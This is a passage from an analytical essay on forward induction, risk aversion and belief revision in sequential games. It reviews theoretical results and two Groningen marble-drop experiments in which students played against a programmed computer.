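$$\sum_y p(y)\,\varphi(U(y,s)) > \varphi(U(x,s))$$

For a concave function, the value at an average is at least the average of the values (Jensen's inequality), so

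$$\varphi\Big(\sum_y p(y)\,U(y,s)\Big) \ge \sum_y p(y)\,\varphi(U(y,s)) > \varphi(U(x,s))$$

Since φ is increasing, the mixture's average original payoff must exceed U(x, s). The mixture therefore already dominated x before the change.

To show that concavity is also necessary, Curello and colleagues use a table like the one above, but the safe action pays exactly the average of the two risky payoffs, which is 2 in our example. A coin toss between A and B then has the same expected payoff as the safe action. If φ is not concave, one can choose the two risky payoffs so that applying φ gives the toss a higher expected payoff than the safe action, which is then dominated.

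Insurance shows why the cases must stay separate. If an insurer replaces C's payoff of 4 or 0 with a sure 2, C bears less risk, but C's payoff when P goes left depends on what C would have received if P had gone right. Both A and B then beat the safe action at every level of risk aversion, including levels at which the safe action made sense before.

Curello and colleagues also consider a person with a fallback that the observer doesn't know about. The fallback affects choices in the same way as a fall in risk aversion, so it can never explain a choice that is dominated under the visible payoffs.

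### Why sequential games are different

Weinstein, Battigalli and colleagues, and Curello and colleagues all prove their results about rationalizability for games with simultaneous moves. The induction in their proofs fails when P has to explain a surprising move. Under extensive-form rationalizability, P may believe anything after a move that no rational plan contains. If greater risk aversion makes a plan containing that move rational, P must adopt that plan as the explanation and give up the other beliefs, so P may lose a plan when C gains one.

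A small game constructed here to test the point shows this happening. C moves first and chooses A, B or M. If C chooses A or B, P goes left or right without seeing which of the two C chose. If C chooses M, P sees this and can stop or pass. If P passes, C chooses between e and f.

| How the game ends | C gets | P gets |
|---|---|---|
| A and left, or B and right | 4 | 0 |
| A and right, or B and left | 0 | 4 |
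| M, P stops | 1.5 | 2 |
| M, P passes, C plays e | 1.5 | 1 |
| M, P passes, C plays f | 0 | 4 |

At r = 0, C does better by tossing a coin between A and B than by following any plan that begins with M, because no such plan gives C more than 1.5. M is therefore not part of any rational plan. After seeing M, P may expect anything, including f, which gives up 1.5 marbles, so stopping and passing are both defensible replies.

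At r = 0.5, playing M and then e is sensible for a C who can't tell whether P will go left or right, but playing M and then f is still foolish. P now has an explanation for M and must expect e. P therefore stops, because passing would bring 1 instead of 2. Raising C's risk aversion removes passing from P's defensible plans, even if P becomes equally cautious. So under extensive-form rationalizability, more risk aversion does not always enlarge every player's set of defensible plans.

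In this game, if the opponent is presumed to be risk averse, a deviation that would otherwise be inexplicable can be explained as caution. Battigalli's earlier result that attitudes to risk don't matter still holds, because it covers a class of games in which players see every earlier move, whereas P here cannot tell A from B.

The static result extends to one person making a series of choices. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) consider an observer who knows a person's utility but not what the person has learned along the way. The observer asks whether some initial belief and stream of news could make the observed choices optimal. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that greater risk aversion never reduces the set of choices that can be explained this way.

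In one of their examples, a firm can bet immediately on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it doesn't. It can also wait, which multiplies either payoff by δ. Choosing immediately by coin toss earns 4 on average, whichever technology is right, while waiting earns at most 5δ, so a risk-neutral firm has no reason to wait if δ is below 0.80. If the payoffs are money and the firm's owner has r = 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.79. If δ is below 0.60, the firm has no reason to wait whatever its attitude to risk, because even a wrong immediate bet earns 3, which is more than 5δ.

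C's problem differs from the firm's because P draws conclusions from M, whereas a technology can't infer anything from the firm's delay. P's conclusions make the backward induction fail.

### Revising beliefs about the opponent's tastes

So far we have assumed that P knows C's r. If P doesn't know r, M is evidence about it. P can still believe that C is rational and conclude that C's r is at least 0.29.

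Andrés Perea developed a general theory of this kind in 2006 and 2007. In his theory, players always believe that their opponents are choosing optimally, and explain surprises by revising their beliefs about what the opponents want. He limits these revisions with a principle he calls proper belief revision. If two of C's plans could both have led to the move that P has just seen, P should keep the same belief about how C ranks them relative to each other.

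In Game 1, b is consistent with both b;e and b;f. Before the game, P expects C to believe that P will take the 4 at the end, which makes taking the 3 better for C than gambling. After b, P still believes that C prefers the 3 to gambling, so P expects C to take the 3 and therefore stops. P instead revises its belief about how C values ending the game at once. Perhaps C dislikes finishing before P has had a turn. Perea proved that in games without ties where players see all earlier moves, his principles lead to the backward-induction choices.

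So P can regard b as deliberate and rational and still give the reply that backward induction recommends, but only by attributing an unusual preference to C. A C who plays b expecting P to stop must prefer 1 marble after b to 4 marbles now. If P thinks C cares only about C's own marbles, no revision of r can explain b unless P also drops the belief that C expects P to stop. In that case, C's decision to forgo 4 marbles implies that C is trying to get 6.

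Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine (1988) asked which equilibria a theorist can still reject if players give a small probability to their opponents having payoffs other than the ones the theorist wrote down. Such probabilities hardly matter until a surprise occurs, and then they can determine how a player responds. Suppose P thinks there is a 98% chance that C would never play b, a 1.5% chance that C would play b and take the 3, and a 0.5% chance that C would play b and gamble. After b, the chance that C will gamble is 25%, and a P with r = 0.5 stops, since passing requires about 41%. If the two small probabilities are swapped, the chance is 75% and P passes, yet few people could say in advance which of these forecasts they held.

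### How fragile is forward induction?

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, show that small misunderstandings about payoffs can undo forward induction. In their main example, player C can stop at once for a payoff of 2. If C plays on, player P can stop, which gives both players 0, or pass. If P passes, C chooses between an outcome that gives C 2 and P −1 and one that gives each player 1.

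If everyone knows these payoffs, a rational C might play on, but only if C is certain that P will pass. P can therefore explain C's move as rational, so P expects C to take the 2 at the end and stops. C foresees this and stops at once.

Now suppose P wrongly believes that stopping at once would have brought C 2.01, while C knows that it would have brought only 1.99 and knows about P's mistake. To P, C's decision to play on looks irrational at every level of confidence. P may then believe anything about C's next move and may pass in the hope of getting 1, so C can profit by pretending to be foolish. The result is the same however small P's error is. As in the game with M, this happens because extensive-form rationalizability restricts P's beliefs only after moves that are part of some rational plan.

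The predictions of backwards rationalizability, in which P may treat a surprise as a mistake, still hold under these errors. The predictions of forward induction also hold under small errors in the probabilities that players assign, as long as everyone agrees on which preferences are possible.

However, the example depends on a relevant tie, since C gets exactly 2 both from stopping at once and from the best ending after playing on. Given P's error, C would have to be 99.5% sure that P will pass before risking 1.99 to gain 0.01. Game 1 has no such tie. P's explanation of b would fail only if P thought that stopping at once gave C 6 marbles or more, and b;e would become sensible only if P thought it gave C 3 or fewer. An error of a hundredth of a marble therefore makes no difference in Game 1, and neither does an error about r.

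The game with M is more sensitive to P's estimate of C's r. If P estimates it at 0.30, P has to expect e, but at 0.28 P may expect anything. Laboratory measurements of risk aversion are far too imprecise to distinguish these two values.

Forward induction can also fail because P considers too many tastes possible. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that if, for each plan, players can imagine an opponent for whom it is the dominant choice, then extensive-form rationalizability, backwards rationalizability and ordinary rationalizability all give the same predictions. Players can then explain any move by some taste, so explaining an opponent's past moves no longer helps them narrow down what the opponent will do next. Unknown risk aversion alone does not meet this condition in Game 1, because b;e is not a sensible plan at any r.

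### When the responder has no probabilities

All these proposals give P probabilities for C's next move, or at least let P choose some. Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in Extensive Games*, assumes instead that P has none after a deviation. A theory of rational play describes what rational players do, so every other move is irrational by that standard, and the theory gives no grounds for expecting one irrational move over another. Rothe also assumes that P is so averse to this uncertainty that P judges each option by its worst outcome.

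In his example, whose payoffs are utilities, C can take 4 at the start. If C declines, both players choose at once, C between L and R, and P between T and B:

| After C gives up the 4 | C plays L | C plays R |
|---|---|---|
| P plays T | P gets 1, C gets 1 | P gets −99, C gets 0 |
| P plays B | P gets 0, C gets 3 | P gets 0, C gets 0 |

C gave up 4 and can now get at most 3, so no belief or attitude to risk can explain that choice. L is better for C than R whatever P does, and P would play T if P could rely on C to see that. But P has just seen C make an indefensible choice and could lose 99 by playing T, so in Rothe's analysis P plays B.

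Formally, P begins with a small probability ε that C is not rational. If a rational C would make the observed move with probability π, P's doubt rises to

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-(1-\varepsilon)(1-\pi)}$$

The formula is pessimistic because P assumes that an irrational C was certain to make this move. When π = 0, ε′ equals 1, so P becomes certain that C is irrational even if P's initial doubt about C's rationality was very small. P then weights the payoff against a rational C by 1 − ε′ and the worst possible payoff by ε′.

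The doubt grows more slowly if C gave up only 2, because a rational C might play on in the hope of getting 3. If the initial doubt is 0.5%, a rational C plays on about half the time in Rothe's equilibrium. The move doubles P's doubt to 1%, which makes P indifferent between T and B.

The same method applies to P's choice in Reny's game. In the backward-induction solution a rational C never plays b, so π = 0 and P has to judge each option by its worst case. Stopping brings 2 for certain and passing might bring 1, so P stops. P's r doesn't matter because the comparison uses only the order of 2 and 1, and C's r doesn't matter because P makes no forecast. The answer agrees with backward induction, although P hasn't assumed that C will be rational from now on.

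Here the worst-case rule and extreme risk aversion have similar effects, since at a high enough r P would stop unless almost certain that C will gamble, but the two differ in general. Battigalli and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for aversion to unknown probabilities, and then found that it fails for the worst-case rule. In their counterexample, one action pays 2/7 in one case and 6/7 in the other. A second action pays 1 in one case and 0 in the other, a third pays the reverse, and a fourth always pays 1/3. At even odds, the first action is best, with an average of 4/7, and it remains defensible at every finite degree of aversion. Under the worst-case rule it is never the best choice, because someone who thinks both cases possible prefers the sure 1/3, and someone who is certain of one case prefers whichever action pays 1 there.

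Players who dislike unknown probabilities can also make plans that they later abandon. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) examines this problem in sequential games. P's case is a mild example. Before the game starts, the worst outcome of planning to stop after b is 1, because C may end the game at once, and the worst outcome of planning to pass is also 1. If P judges plans by their worst outcomes, P is indifferent between the two in advance but strictly prefers stopping once C has played b.

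### Is total ignorance a fair assumption?

Rothe has a good argument against the obvious alternative of treating all of C's moves as equally likely. Those odds depend on how one counts the moves. Suppose C could take the 3 by pressing either of two identical buttons. Equal odds over three moves would cut the chance of the gamble from 50% to 33%, and a P with r = 0.5 would switch from passing to stopping, even though the extra button doesn't change the worst case.

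Avoiding arbitrary odds doesn't require the most pessimistic attitude, though, and Rothe calls complete aversion to uncertainty extreme. He mentions a rule associated with Leonid Hurwicz, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. Under that rule, P passes if the weight on the best outcome is at least as large as the lowest probability of a gamble at which P would pass under an ordinary forecast. The weight expresses P's optimism rather than knowledge about C. Rothe sets the rule aside because a freely chosen weight would weaken the theory's predictions.

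He also concedes that experiments show people depart systematically from rational play. In Rothe's own example, total ignorance makes little difference, because with 99 at stake, a risk-neutral P who thought C 98% likely to play L would still avoid T. But in Reny's game, P risks one marble to gain two, and even at r = 1 would pass if the chance of a gamble reached 50%, so any reasonable information about how people behave after b could change P's choice.

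P also has some information before any experiment. No attitude to risk can justify giving up the 4 in Rothe's example, but in Game 1 a C who trusts P to leave the 6 can justify b at any r. Rothe's rule treats the two moves alike because a rational player makes neither in equilibrium. If P follows the rule in Game 1, P keeps 2 marbles even when C has given up 4 to gamble, although passing would then have brought P 4.

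## The first marble-drop experiment (2015)

Rothe's rule needs no data on how people behave after a surprising move. Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment to collect such data at the University of Groningen, which they presented in 2015 and published in 2016. They knew of no earlier test of forward induction in games where players see every previous move. Most earlier experiments had offered a safe payoff at the start, followed by a stage where players could not see each other's choices.

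Fifty students played P, and a computer played C. The students knew little or no game theory. *Studying strategies and types of players* (Ghosh and Verbrugge, 2018) reports that the experimenters turned away two candidates who had taken a game theory course.

On the screen, a marble dropped through a series of trapdoors into one of several bins. The participant opened the orange trapdoors and the computer opened the blue ones. Each side's score was the number of marbles of its own colour in the bin where the dropped marble landed. After 14 practice games, each participant played 48 test games in eight rounds of six. The experimenters switched left and right between rounds so that a game looked different each time it was repeated.

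Participants received €10 plus 4 cents for every marble they won, for a total of between €14.10 and €14.85. A single choice was usually worth one or two marbles, or 4 to 8 cents, so participants had little financial incentive to think hard.

### What the participants knew about the computer

Participants read on their instruction sheet that the computer "thinks that you already have a plan for that game", plays its best response to that plan, and does not learn from earlier games. This was true, because Ghosh and colleagues had fixed the computer's strategy for every round in advance, and each strategy was optimal against some plan that a participant could have had. In each of the four games where the computer moved first, the computer ended play at once in two of the eight rounds and played on in the other six.

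Ghosh and colleagues chose a computer opponent partly because two people who meet repeatedly can build up cooperation, which would hide how they reason about a single game. People may think differently about a machine, but Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Hedden and Zhang, who falsely told some subjects that their opponent was human and found that this made little difference to their decisions.

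A participant who took the instructions literally could rule out several readings of b. It couldn't be a slip, because the computer always plays a best response to something. It couldn't reveal a taste for risk either. The computer acts on one definite plan, so each of its moves leads to a known number of marbles, and it picks the move that leads to the most.

### The six games

The games had the same four moves as the ones discussed so far but different payoffs, so "Game 1" and "Game 2" in this section mean the 2015 versions. The table leaves out two payoffs that don't affect what either player should do after b.

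| | C gets by stopping at once (a) | P gets by stopping (c) | C takes the sure amount (e) | C gambles, P plays g | C gambles, P plays h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3 | 2 | C 2, P 0 | C 0, P 3 | C 4, P 1 |
| Game 2 | 2 | 2 | C 3, P 0 | C 0, P 3 | C 4, P 1 |
| Game 3 | 3 | 3 | C 2, P 2 | C 1, P 4 | C 4, P 4 |
| Game 4 | 2 | 3 | C 3, P 2 | C 1, P 4 | C 4, P 4 |

Game 2 is Game 1 with the computer's payoffs at a and e swapped, and Game 4 differs from Game 3 in the same way. Games 1′ and 3′ are truncated versions of Games 1 and 3 in which P moves first, so the computer has given up nothing before P's first choice.

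In Games 1 and 2, each method prescribes the same move as in the versions discussed earlier. Under backward induction, P should stop in both games. Under forward induction, P should pass in Game 1, because a computer that gave up 3 must be aiming for the 4, and stop in Game 2, because the computer gave up only 2 and can now collect 3.

In Games 3 and 4, P gets 4 at the end either way, so backward induction permits every move. Forward induction still requires P to pass in Game 3, but it allows either move in Game 4, where the computer could reasonably be aiming for the 3 or the 4. The truncated games contain no surprising move to explain, so under both methods P stops in Game 1′ and may stop or pass in Game 3′.

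Halder, Sharma and colleagues (2015), in *How do adults reason about their opponent?*, drew four predictions from this for the same experiment. If participants use forward induction, they should pass more often in Game 1 than in Game 2 or Game 1′, and more often in Game 3 than in Game 4 or Game 3′.

### Results

Two of the four comparisons came out as predicted. As a group, participants passed more often in Game 1 than in Game 2, and more often in Game 3 than in Game 4. Of the 50 participants, 42 passed at least as often in Game 1 as in Game 2, and 47 passed at least as often in Game 3 as in Game 4.

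"At least as often" is a generous standard because it includes everyone who made the same choices in both games, even those who always stopped or always passed. Ghosh and Verbrugge later cite the 42 as evidence that about 84% of players followed a line of reasoning in which P passes because P believes the computer will not take its sure amount. The figure can't support that, since someone who always stopped would be among the 42.

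Comparisons with the truncated games counted against forward induction. Only two participants passed much more often in Game 1 than in Game 1′, and four passed slightly more often, while 24 passed more often in Game 1′. Two participants passed much more often in Game 3 than in Game 3′, and ten passed slightly more often, while 17 passed more often in Game 3′. The Game 3 result matters less because forward induction also allows P to pass in Game 3′.

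The figure of 24 may be too high. Participants had six chances to pass in Game 1 and eight in Game 1′, and Ghosh and colleagues do not say whether they compared the number of passes or the share of chances taken. If they compared the number, someone who passed at every chance would seem to pass more readily in Game 1′, the truncated game. But this could not have hidden many people who used forward induction, because a participant who followed it strictly would have passed six times in Game 1 and never in Game 1′, and at most two of the 50 came close to that.

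Participants could also reasonably pass in Game 1′. Both methods have P stop there because they assume that the computer expects P to take the 3 at the end, but participants knew only that the computer was responding to some plan. In Game 1 it kept playing b, which is a best response only to a plan in which P gives up two marbles at the last move. A participant who noticed this could expect the same in Game 1′ and pass in both games. But this reasoning gives no grounds for passing less often in Game 1, where the computer's first move shows that it will gamble.

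### The rival explanation

Ghosh and colleagues also asked participants during the experiment what they had expected the computer to do next. Half the participants were asked in four of the eight rounds (up to 24 questions each) and the other half in two (up to 12 each). The extra questions made no detectable difference to their choices (p = 0.21). Halder and colleagues found 96 answers, about two per person, that did not match the choice the participant had just made. Participants may have been justifying their choices after the fact, but those who passed generally said they expected the computer to gamble.

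The participants may have reached that forecast without considering what the computer had given up. They could simply have compared the amount it could take for sure with the gamble still ahead of it, and asked which it would prefer. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to forward induction. The comparisons look like this if the computer thinks g and h equally likely:

| | Sure amount | Gamble | Average of the gamble | Certainty equivalent at r = 0.5 |
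|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2 | 0 or 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Game 2 | 3 | 0 or 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Game 3 | 2 | 1 or 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Game 4 | 3 | 1 or 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The explanation works well for Games 3 and 4. The gamble is worth more than the sure 2 in Game 3 and less than the sure 3 in Game 4, whether the computer is risk-neutral or has *r* = 0.5. The preference in Game 3 disappears only when *r* reaches 1. So a participant who thought of the computer as an ordinary, fairly cautious person would pass in Game 3 and stop in Game 4 without considering *a*.

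Ghosh and colleagues make the same argument for Games 1 and 2, but with a mistaken figure. In discussing Game 1, they describe the gamble as 4 against 1, which averages 2.5 and beats the sure 2. But in their own description of the game, the computer gets 0 if P plays g, and Halder and colleagues also report that the computer gets no marbles at this ending. The discussion is also inconsistent, because Ghosh and colleagues give the low prize in Game 2 as 0, and the two games differ only at a and e.

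With the correct figure, the even gamble in Game 1 averages exactly 2. A risk-neutral computer would be indifferent, and one with any aversion to risk would take the sure amount. Under the rival explanation, participants therefore have no reason to expect a gamble.

It can still explain why they passed more often in Game 1 than in Game 2. In Game 1, a computer with even a slight taste for risk would gamble. In Game 2, it would need an r below about −1.4, because the sure amount is a full marble above the gamble's average payoff. A participant who was unsure of the computer's taste for risk would therefore think it more likely to gamble in Game 1. On this explanation, the difference between the games depends on participants who thought the computer liked risk or believed it had a better than even chance of getting the 4.

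Comparing Game 1 with Game 2, or Game 3 with Game 4, could not separate the two explanations. Swapping the payoffs at a and e lowers what the computer gave up from 3 to 2, which matters for forward induction, and raises what the computer can still take from 2 to 3, which matters for presumed risk aversion. Both changes make P less willing to pass.

Only the truncated games can distinguish between these explanations, because they remove *a* and leave everything else unchanged. If participants ignored *a*, they should have behaved the same way in Games 1 and 1′. The 20 who passed equally often in both games fit this prediction best. The other 24 don't fit it well, unless the unequal number of rounds explains the difference or the computer's strange first move made them more careful.

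### What participants wrote

At the end, participants described in their own words how they thought the computer would choose. One expected it to prefer a "safe" option worth 2 or 3 marbles to a "dangerous" one that could bring 0, 1 or 4. This matches the table above, where the sure amount is always 2 or 3 and the gamble always offers either 4 or a lower amount of 0 or 1. This participant thought the computer was cautious in all of the games and did not mention a. Another calculated that a side with 4 and 1 marbles averaged 2.5 and expected the computer to choose it over 2, which is the comparison in Game 3.

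Ghosh and colleagues found one participant whose choices and explanation both suggested forward induction. The participant first assumed that both sides would maximize their marbles, then noticed that the computer did not always act as if it believed this. The participant described what they did from the halfway break onwards whenever the computer seemed to expect them to choose poorly: "I took a risk and I won a lot more". The same reasoning supports passing in Game 1, though the participant arrived at it after 24 games.

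Some participants wrote about both risk and surprise, perhaps combining the two ideas. Ghosh and Verbrugge looked closely at eight people who had played consistently and whose answers considered what the computer thought about them. Four mentioned risk aversion, the computer's or their own, and three mentioned the computer's surprising choices.

### How often people passed

How often participants passed is informative, as are the differences between games. Ghosh and Verbrugge applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their choices, to the first three and last three times each participant had to move in Games 1 to 4. They identified 24 participants who behaved steadily throughout and called them "expected" players, because the differences between games were in the direction forward induction predicts.

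Yet these 24 stopped more often than they passed in Game 1, where forward induction requires P to pass. They also mostly stopped in Game 2 and mostly passed in Games 3 and 4. The rival explanation doesn't fit these choices either, because it implies that P should stop in Game 4.

Participants' own payoffs could explain this pattern more simply. In Games 1 and 2, P can keep 2 marbles or risk getting 0 for a chance of 3. A risk-neutral P should pass only if the computer has at least a 67% chance of gambling, and a P with r = 0.5 should pass only if that chance is at least 82%. In Games 3 and 4, P can keep 3 or risk getting 2 for a chance of 4, and the thresholds fall to 50% and 54%. A participant who put the chance of a gamble at around 60% in every game would make all four of the majority choices. Modest changes in that estimate from game to game, for either of the reasons above, could then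 produce the differences between Games 1 and 2 and between Games 3 and 4.

The chance of getting nothing may have put people off even more than these figures suggest. Ghosh and colleagues mention in 2017 that some participants described the zero payoffs as particularly "bad".

Participants gave up a marble each time they stopped in Game 1. The computer always gambled in that game after playing b, because taking the 2 after declining the 3 is not a best response to any plan. Anyone who trusted the instructions could have worked this out in one step, without assuming anything about the computer's attitude to risk. Most of the steadiest players either did not take that step or were not confident enough in it to risk two marbles to gain one.

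Others may not have forecast the computer's move at all. Ghosh and Verbrugge simulated a player who looks only at P's own marbles and aims for the largest number, which means passing in both truncated games. This simulated player took longer to decide in Game 1′ than in Game 3′. So did the participants whose choices fitted the strategy, who took about 8 seconds in Game 1′ and 7.5 seconds in Game 3′. A simulated player who looked only one step ahead took about 4 seconds in either game. Response times are indirect evidence, but aiming for the largest number of marbles would explain why people passed in Game 1′, where P should stop according to both backward and forward induction.

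Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the experiment did not provide conclusive evidence of forward induction. A cleaner test would change what the computer gives up and keep every payoff after b the same, as they did in their 2017 games.

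## The second marble-drop experiment (2017)

For their second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues recruited another 50 students in Groningen who knew little or no game theory. They changed the payoffs but kept the marble-drop display, the 14 practice games and the eight rounds of six test games. The computer was again programmed to respond to some plan the participant might have.

In all six new games, P chooses between keeping 2 marbles and passing, and C then chooses between a sure 3 and the gamble on 1 or 6. The games differ only in what C gave up to reach this point and what P gets at the end for leaving C the 6. The table gives P's first move under forward induction.

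| | P gets 3 for leaving C the 6 | P gets 4 for leaving C the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| C gave up 4 | Game 1: pass | Game 3: pass |
| C gave up 2 | Game 2: stop | Game 4: either |
| C gave up nothing (P moves first) | Game 1′: stop | Game 3′: either |

Under backward induction, P stops in all three games on the left and may either stop or pass in the games on the right, where P's last move is a tie.

### What changed and why

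Unlike in 2015, Games 1 and 2 are identical after b, and so are Games 3 and 4. A participant who looks only at the rest of the game has no reason to treat the two games in a pair differently.

Ghosh and colleagues also made the gamble close in value to the sure 3, so that participants who assumed the computer was mildly risk-averse could not clearly predict its choice. The experimenters hoped this would rule out the rival explanation of the first experiment, that participants simply compared the computer's sure amount with its gamble.

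The experimenters also removed the unpopular zero payoffs, which made passing less risky. In Game 1, P risked two marbles to gain one in the 2015 version but risks one to gain two in the 2017 version. We should therefore expect more passing than in 2015, however participants interpret b.

The payment also changed. At the end, the experimenters drew one game at random for each participant and paid €3.75 for every marble won in it, so participants received between €3.75 and €15. They wanted a single marble to make a visible difference, and they didn't want earlier winnings to affect later choices. The draw excluded the 8 of 48 games that the computer ended before the participant could choose. With 40 games left, a marble was worth about 9 cents on average, roughly twice its value in 2015.

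The random draw also gives a participant's own caution more influence. In 2015, good and bad luck largely evened out over 48 games, but in 2017 a single bad result could determine the whole payment.

### What the participants did

As a group, participants stopped more often in Game 2 than in Game 1 (p < 0.01), and more often in Game 4 than in Game 3 (p < 0.02). Both differences fit forward induction. The games in each pair are identical after b, so the differences must be related to the 4 or 2 that C gave up. A participant who assumed that computers are cautious or bold, and applied this only to the choice between the 3 and the gamble, would have behaved the same way in both games of a pair. So presumed risk aversion in the rest of the game can't be the whole explanation.

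Attitudes to risk could still matter in another way, because a participant might take the computer's sacrifice of 4 marbles as a sign that it likes risk, and so expect it to gamble. A participant using forward induction would instead infer from the same sacrifice that the computer expects the participant to be generous at the end. Both inferences lead the participant to pass, so we can't tell from the participant's choices which inference they made.

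Participants may also have learned the connection from experience, without reasoning about plans. As in 2015, the computer always gambled after b in Game 1. In Game 2, the experimenters had programmed it to always take the 3. Participants saw their winnings after each game. Passing in Game 1 always gave them the chance to take 4 marbles, while passing in Game 2 always brought them 1.

The experimenters tried to prevent such learning by changing the pictures and asking participants to imagine a different computer opponent in each round. However, their regressions control for the game and the participant but not for the round, so they can't show whether the difference existed before participants had any experience. Comparing only the first rounds would test this better.

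Most individuals hardly distinguished between the games. Ghosh and colleagues counted how many participants stopped at least two more times in one game than in the other:

| | Stopped more in the game where C gave up 2 | Stopped more in the game where C gave up 4 | Little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games 1 and 2 | 14 | 5 | 31 |
| Games 3 and 4 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

If the direction of each difference were decided by a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about one time in 16, and a split of 10 to 0 about one time in 500. The effect in Games 3 and 4 involves fewer people but is more consistent.

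A participant who strictly followed forward induction would pass all six times in Game 1 and never in Game 2, so at most 14 of the 50 participants could have followed it strictly. The 40 who treated Games 3 and 4 alike are weaker evidence against forward induction, because it allows P to pass every time in both.

Participants had 300 chances to pass in Game 1 and reached the last move 181 times. Because the computer always gambled in that game, they must have passed about 60% of the time. Backward induction predicts 0% and forward induction predicts 100%.

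The truncated games are again the hardest to reconcile with forward induction. In Game 1′ the computer has given up nothing and P should stop under both methods, yet only 13 of the 50 participants stopped in more than half of their eight rounds. Ghosh and colleagues judged from graphs of the choices that participants behaved similarly in Games 1′ and 1. If so, C's sacrifice of 4 marbles had little effect on participants' willingness to pass, since most were willing to pass without it. The difference between Games 1 and 2 would then come mostly from Game 2, where some participants suspected, or had learned, that the computer was aiming for the 3.

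Many people overlooked what C had given up, which isn't surprising because the only difference between Games 1 and 2 is the number of the computer's marbles in a bin that the falling marble can no longer reach. Ghosh and colleagues cite experiments by Evans and Krueger with a very simple trust game, in which participants had to open windows on a screen to see the payoffs. Quite a few looked at every one of their own payoffs but not every one of the other player's.

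### "Taking a chance"

Ghosh and colleagues then sorted participants by both of their choices in Games 3 and 4, again using latent class analysis. They left out Games 1 and 2 because participants almost never left the computer the 6 in Game 1 and never reached the last move in Game 2. The analysis produced three classes:

| Share of participants | Usual first choice | Usual last choice |
|---|---|---|
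| 46% | Pass | Leave the computer 1 |
| 34% | Pass | Leave the computer 6 |
| 20% | Stop | Leave the computer 1 |

After the last game, participants looked at a picture of Game 4, said which way each of the four moves would go, and explained why. The experimenters used these answers to classify 40 of the 50 participants as taking a risk themselves and 39 as attributing risk-taking to the computer. The labels match the classes well. The experimenters labeled 37 of the 41 participants in the two classes that usually passed as risk-takers, and 7 of the 9 who usually stopped as risk-averse.

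The match is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters based the labels partly on the moves participants chose in the questionnaire. Someone who usually passed in Game 4 would probably also choose to pass when shown a picture of Game 4, and the experimenters could read this as taking a risk.

The label also doesn't measure risk aversion in the economists' sense, because the experimenters applied it to people who considered the chance of getting more. A participant with r = 0.5, who is more cautious than the average laboratory subject, should still pass if the computer is at least 41% likely to gamble, and might well describe this as taking a chance. The experimenters didn't use an independent measure of risk aversion, such as Holt and Laury's menu of lotteries, which they would have needed to separate bold participants from optimistic ones.

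Participants' descriptions of the computer are even harder to interpret. In the published classification, 23 participants described it as risk-averse and 39 described it as taking risks, including 12 who did both. A single value of r can't easily account for both descriptions, which seem to refer to different moves.

The answers of one of these 12, labelled B0, show how this could happen. B0 expected the first mover to give up 2 marbles for a chance at 3 or 6, and then to take the 3 because leaving the last choice to the other player was "a high risk". Yet in P's position B0 would have passed, hoping for 4 marbles, when B0's own forecast implied that passing would bring only 1. B0 also wrote about "the player" and "the other person", as if both sides were human, although the programmed computer never took a risk in its own terms.

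Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many players saw no need to rationalize the computer's first move and thought the computer was just taking a chance on a higher payoff. Game 4 is a poor basis for this conclusion, because both backward and forward induction allow C to play on there. The participants were right that b needed no special explanation in Game 4, but we can't infer from this what they thought when C gave up 4 in Game 1.

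A participant who answered "it is taking a chance on the 6" may still have been using forward induction, since someone who had worked out that C gave up 4 in order to gamble might say exactly that. The answer is a rival explanation only if the participant would have said the same about a computer that had given up nothing, and the questionnaire didn't ask about that case.

### A rule that looks only at the largest prize

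A simple rule accounts for many of these choices. In *Modeling inference of mental states*, Meijering, Taatgen and colleagues simulated a player who begins by comparing only the payoff from stopping now with the largest payoff still ahead. If the payoff ahead is larger, the player goes on without considering whether the opponent will let them reach it. Meijering and colleagues call this strategy risk-seeking.

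When the rule leads to bad results, the simulated player starts to assume that the opponent follows it too. If that also fails, the player assumes that the opponent expects the player to follow it. Applied to the 2017 games, these steps lead to different moves:

1. P looks only at P's own marbles. There is a 4 ahead, which is more than 2, so P passes in every game.
2. P assumes that C uses the rule. C sees a 6 ahead, which is more than 3, so C will gamble. P will then be able to take 4, and again passes in every game.
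3. P assumes that C expects P to use the rule at the last move. In Games 1, 2 and 1′, P would take the 4 and leave C with 1, so C will take the 3 and P stops. In the other games P is indifferent at the end, and the rule gives no clear answer.

None of these steps involves what C gave up. A participant at the first or second step would therefore pass in all six games and treat the games in each pair alike, as most participants roughly did. A participant at the second step would also describe the computer as trying to get the 6, as many participants did in the questionnaire.

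Other experiments also support the model. In an earlier marble-drop study, participants who had trained on 24 easy games did well on those, got worse when harder games began, and then slowly improved. The simulation reproduced this pattern, and half of the simulated players had reached the third step after about 40 of the harder games. Meijering and colleagues also reanalysed a study of children aged 8 to 10. Among the children who chose consistently, most followed the simplest form of the rule when making their own moves.

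Participants in those studies faced a rational computer, so they often ended up with fewer marbles when they passed in the hope of a large prize. Following this rule was less harmful against the 2017 computer. In Games 1 and 3, P could always get 4 by passing, so participants had less reason to give the rule up.

The rule can't explain any effect of the prize's size, however, because it depends only on which payoff is larger. It would give the same answers whether the computer's top prize was 4, as in 2015, or 6. Ghosh and colleagues think the larger prize mattered because it seems to have encouraged participants to believe that the computer would take a risk to get it. If they are right, the new payoffs removed one cardinal effect but introduced another.

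Participants also stopped more often in Games 1 and 2 than in Games 3 and 4. The first two steps of reasoning can't explain this, because under both of them P passes in all four games. The third step could, since under it P stops in Games 1 and 2, but there is no clear answer in Games 3 and 4. Someone at that step might think that C is more hopeful of getting the 6, and so more likely to gamble, when P loses nothing by being generous. Other participants may just have been attracted to a game with two 4s for them at the end.

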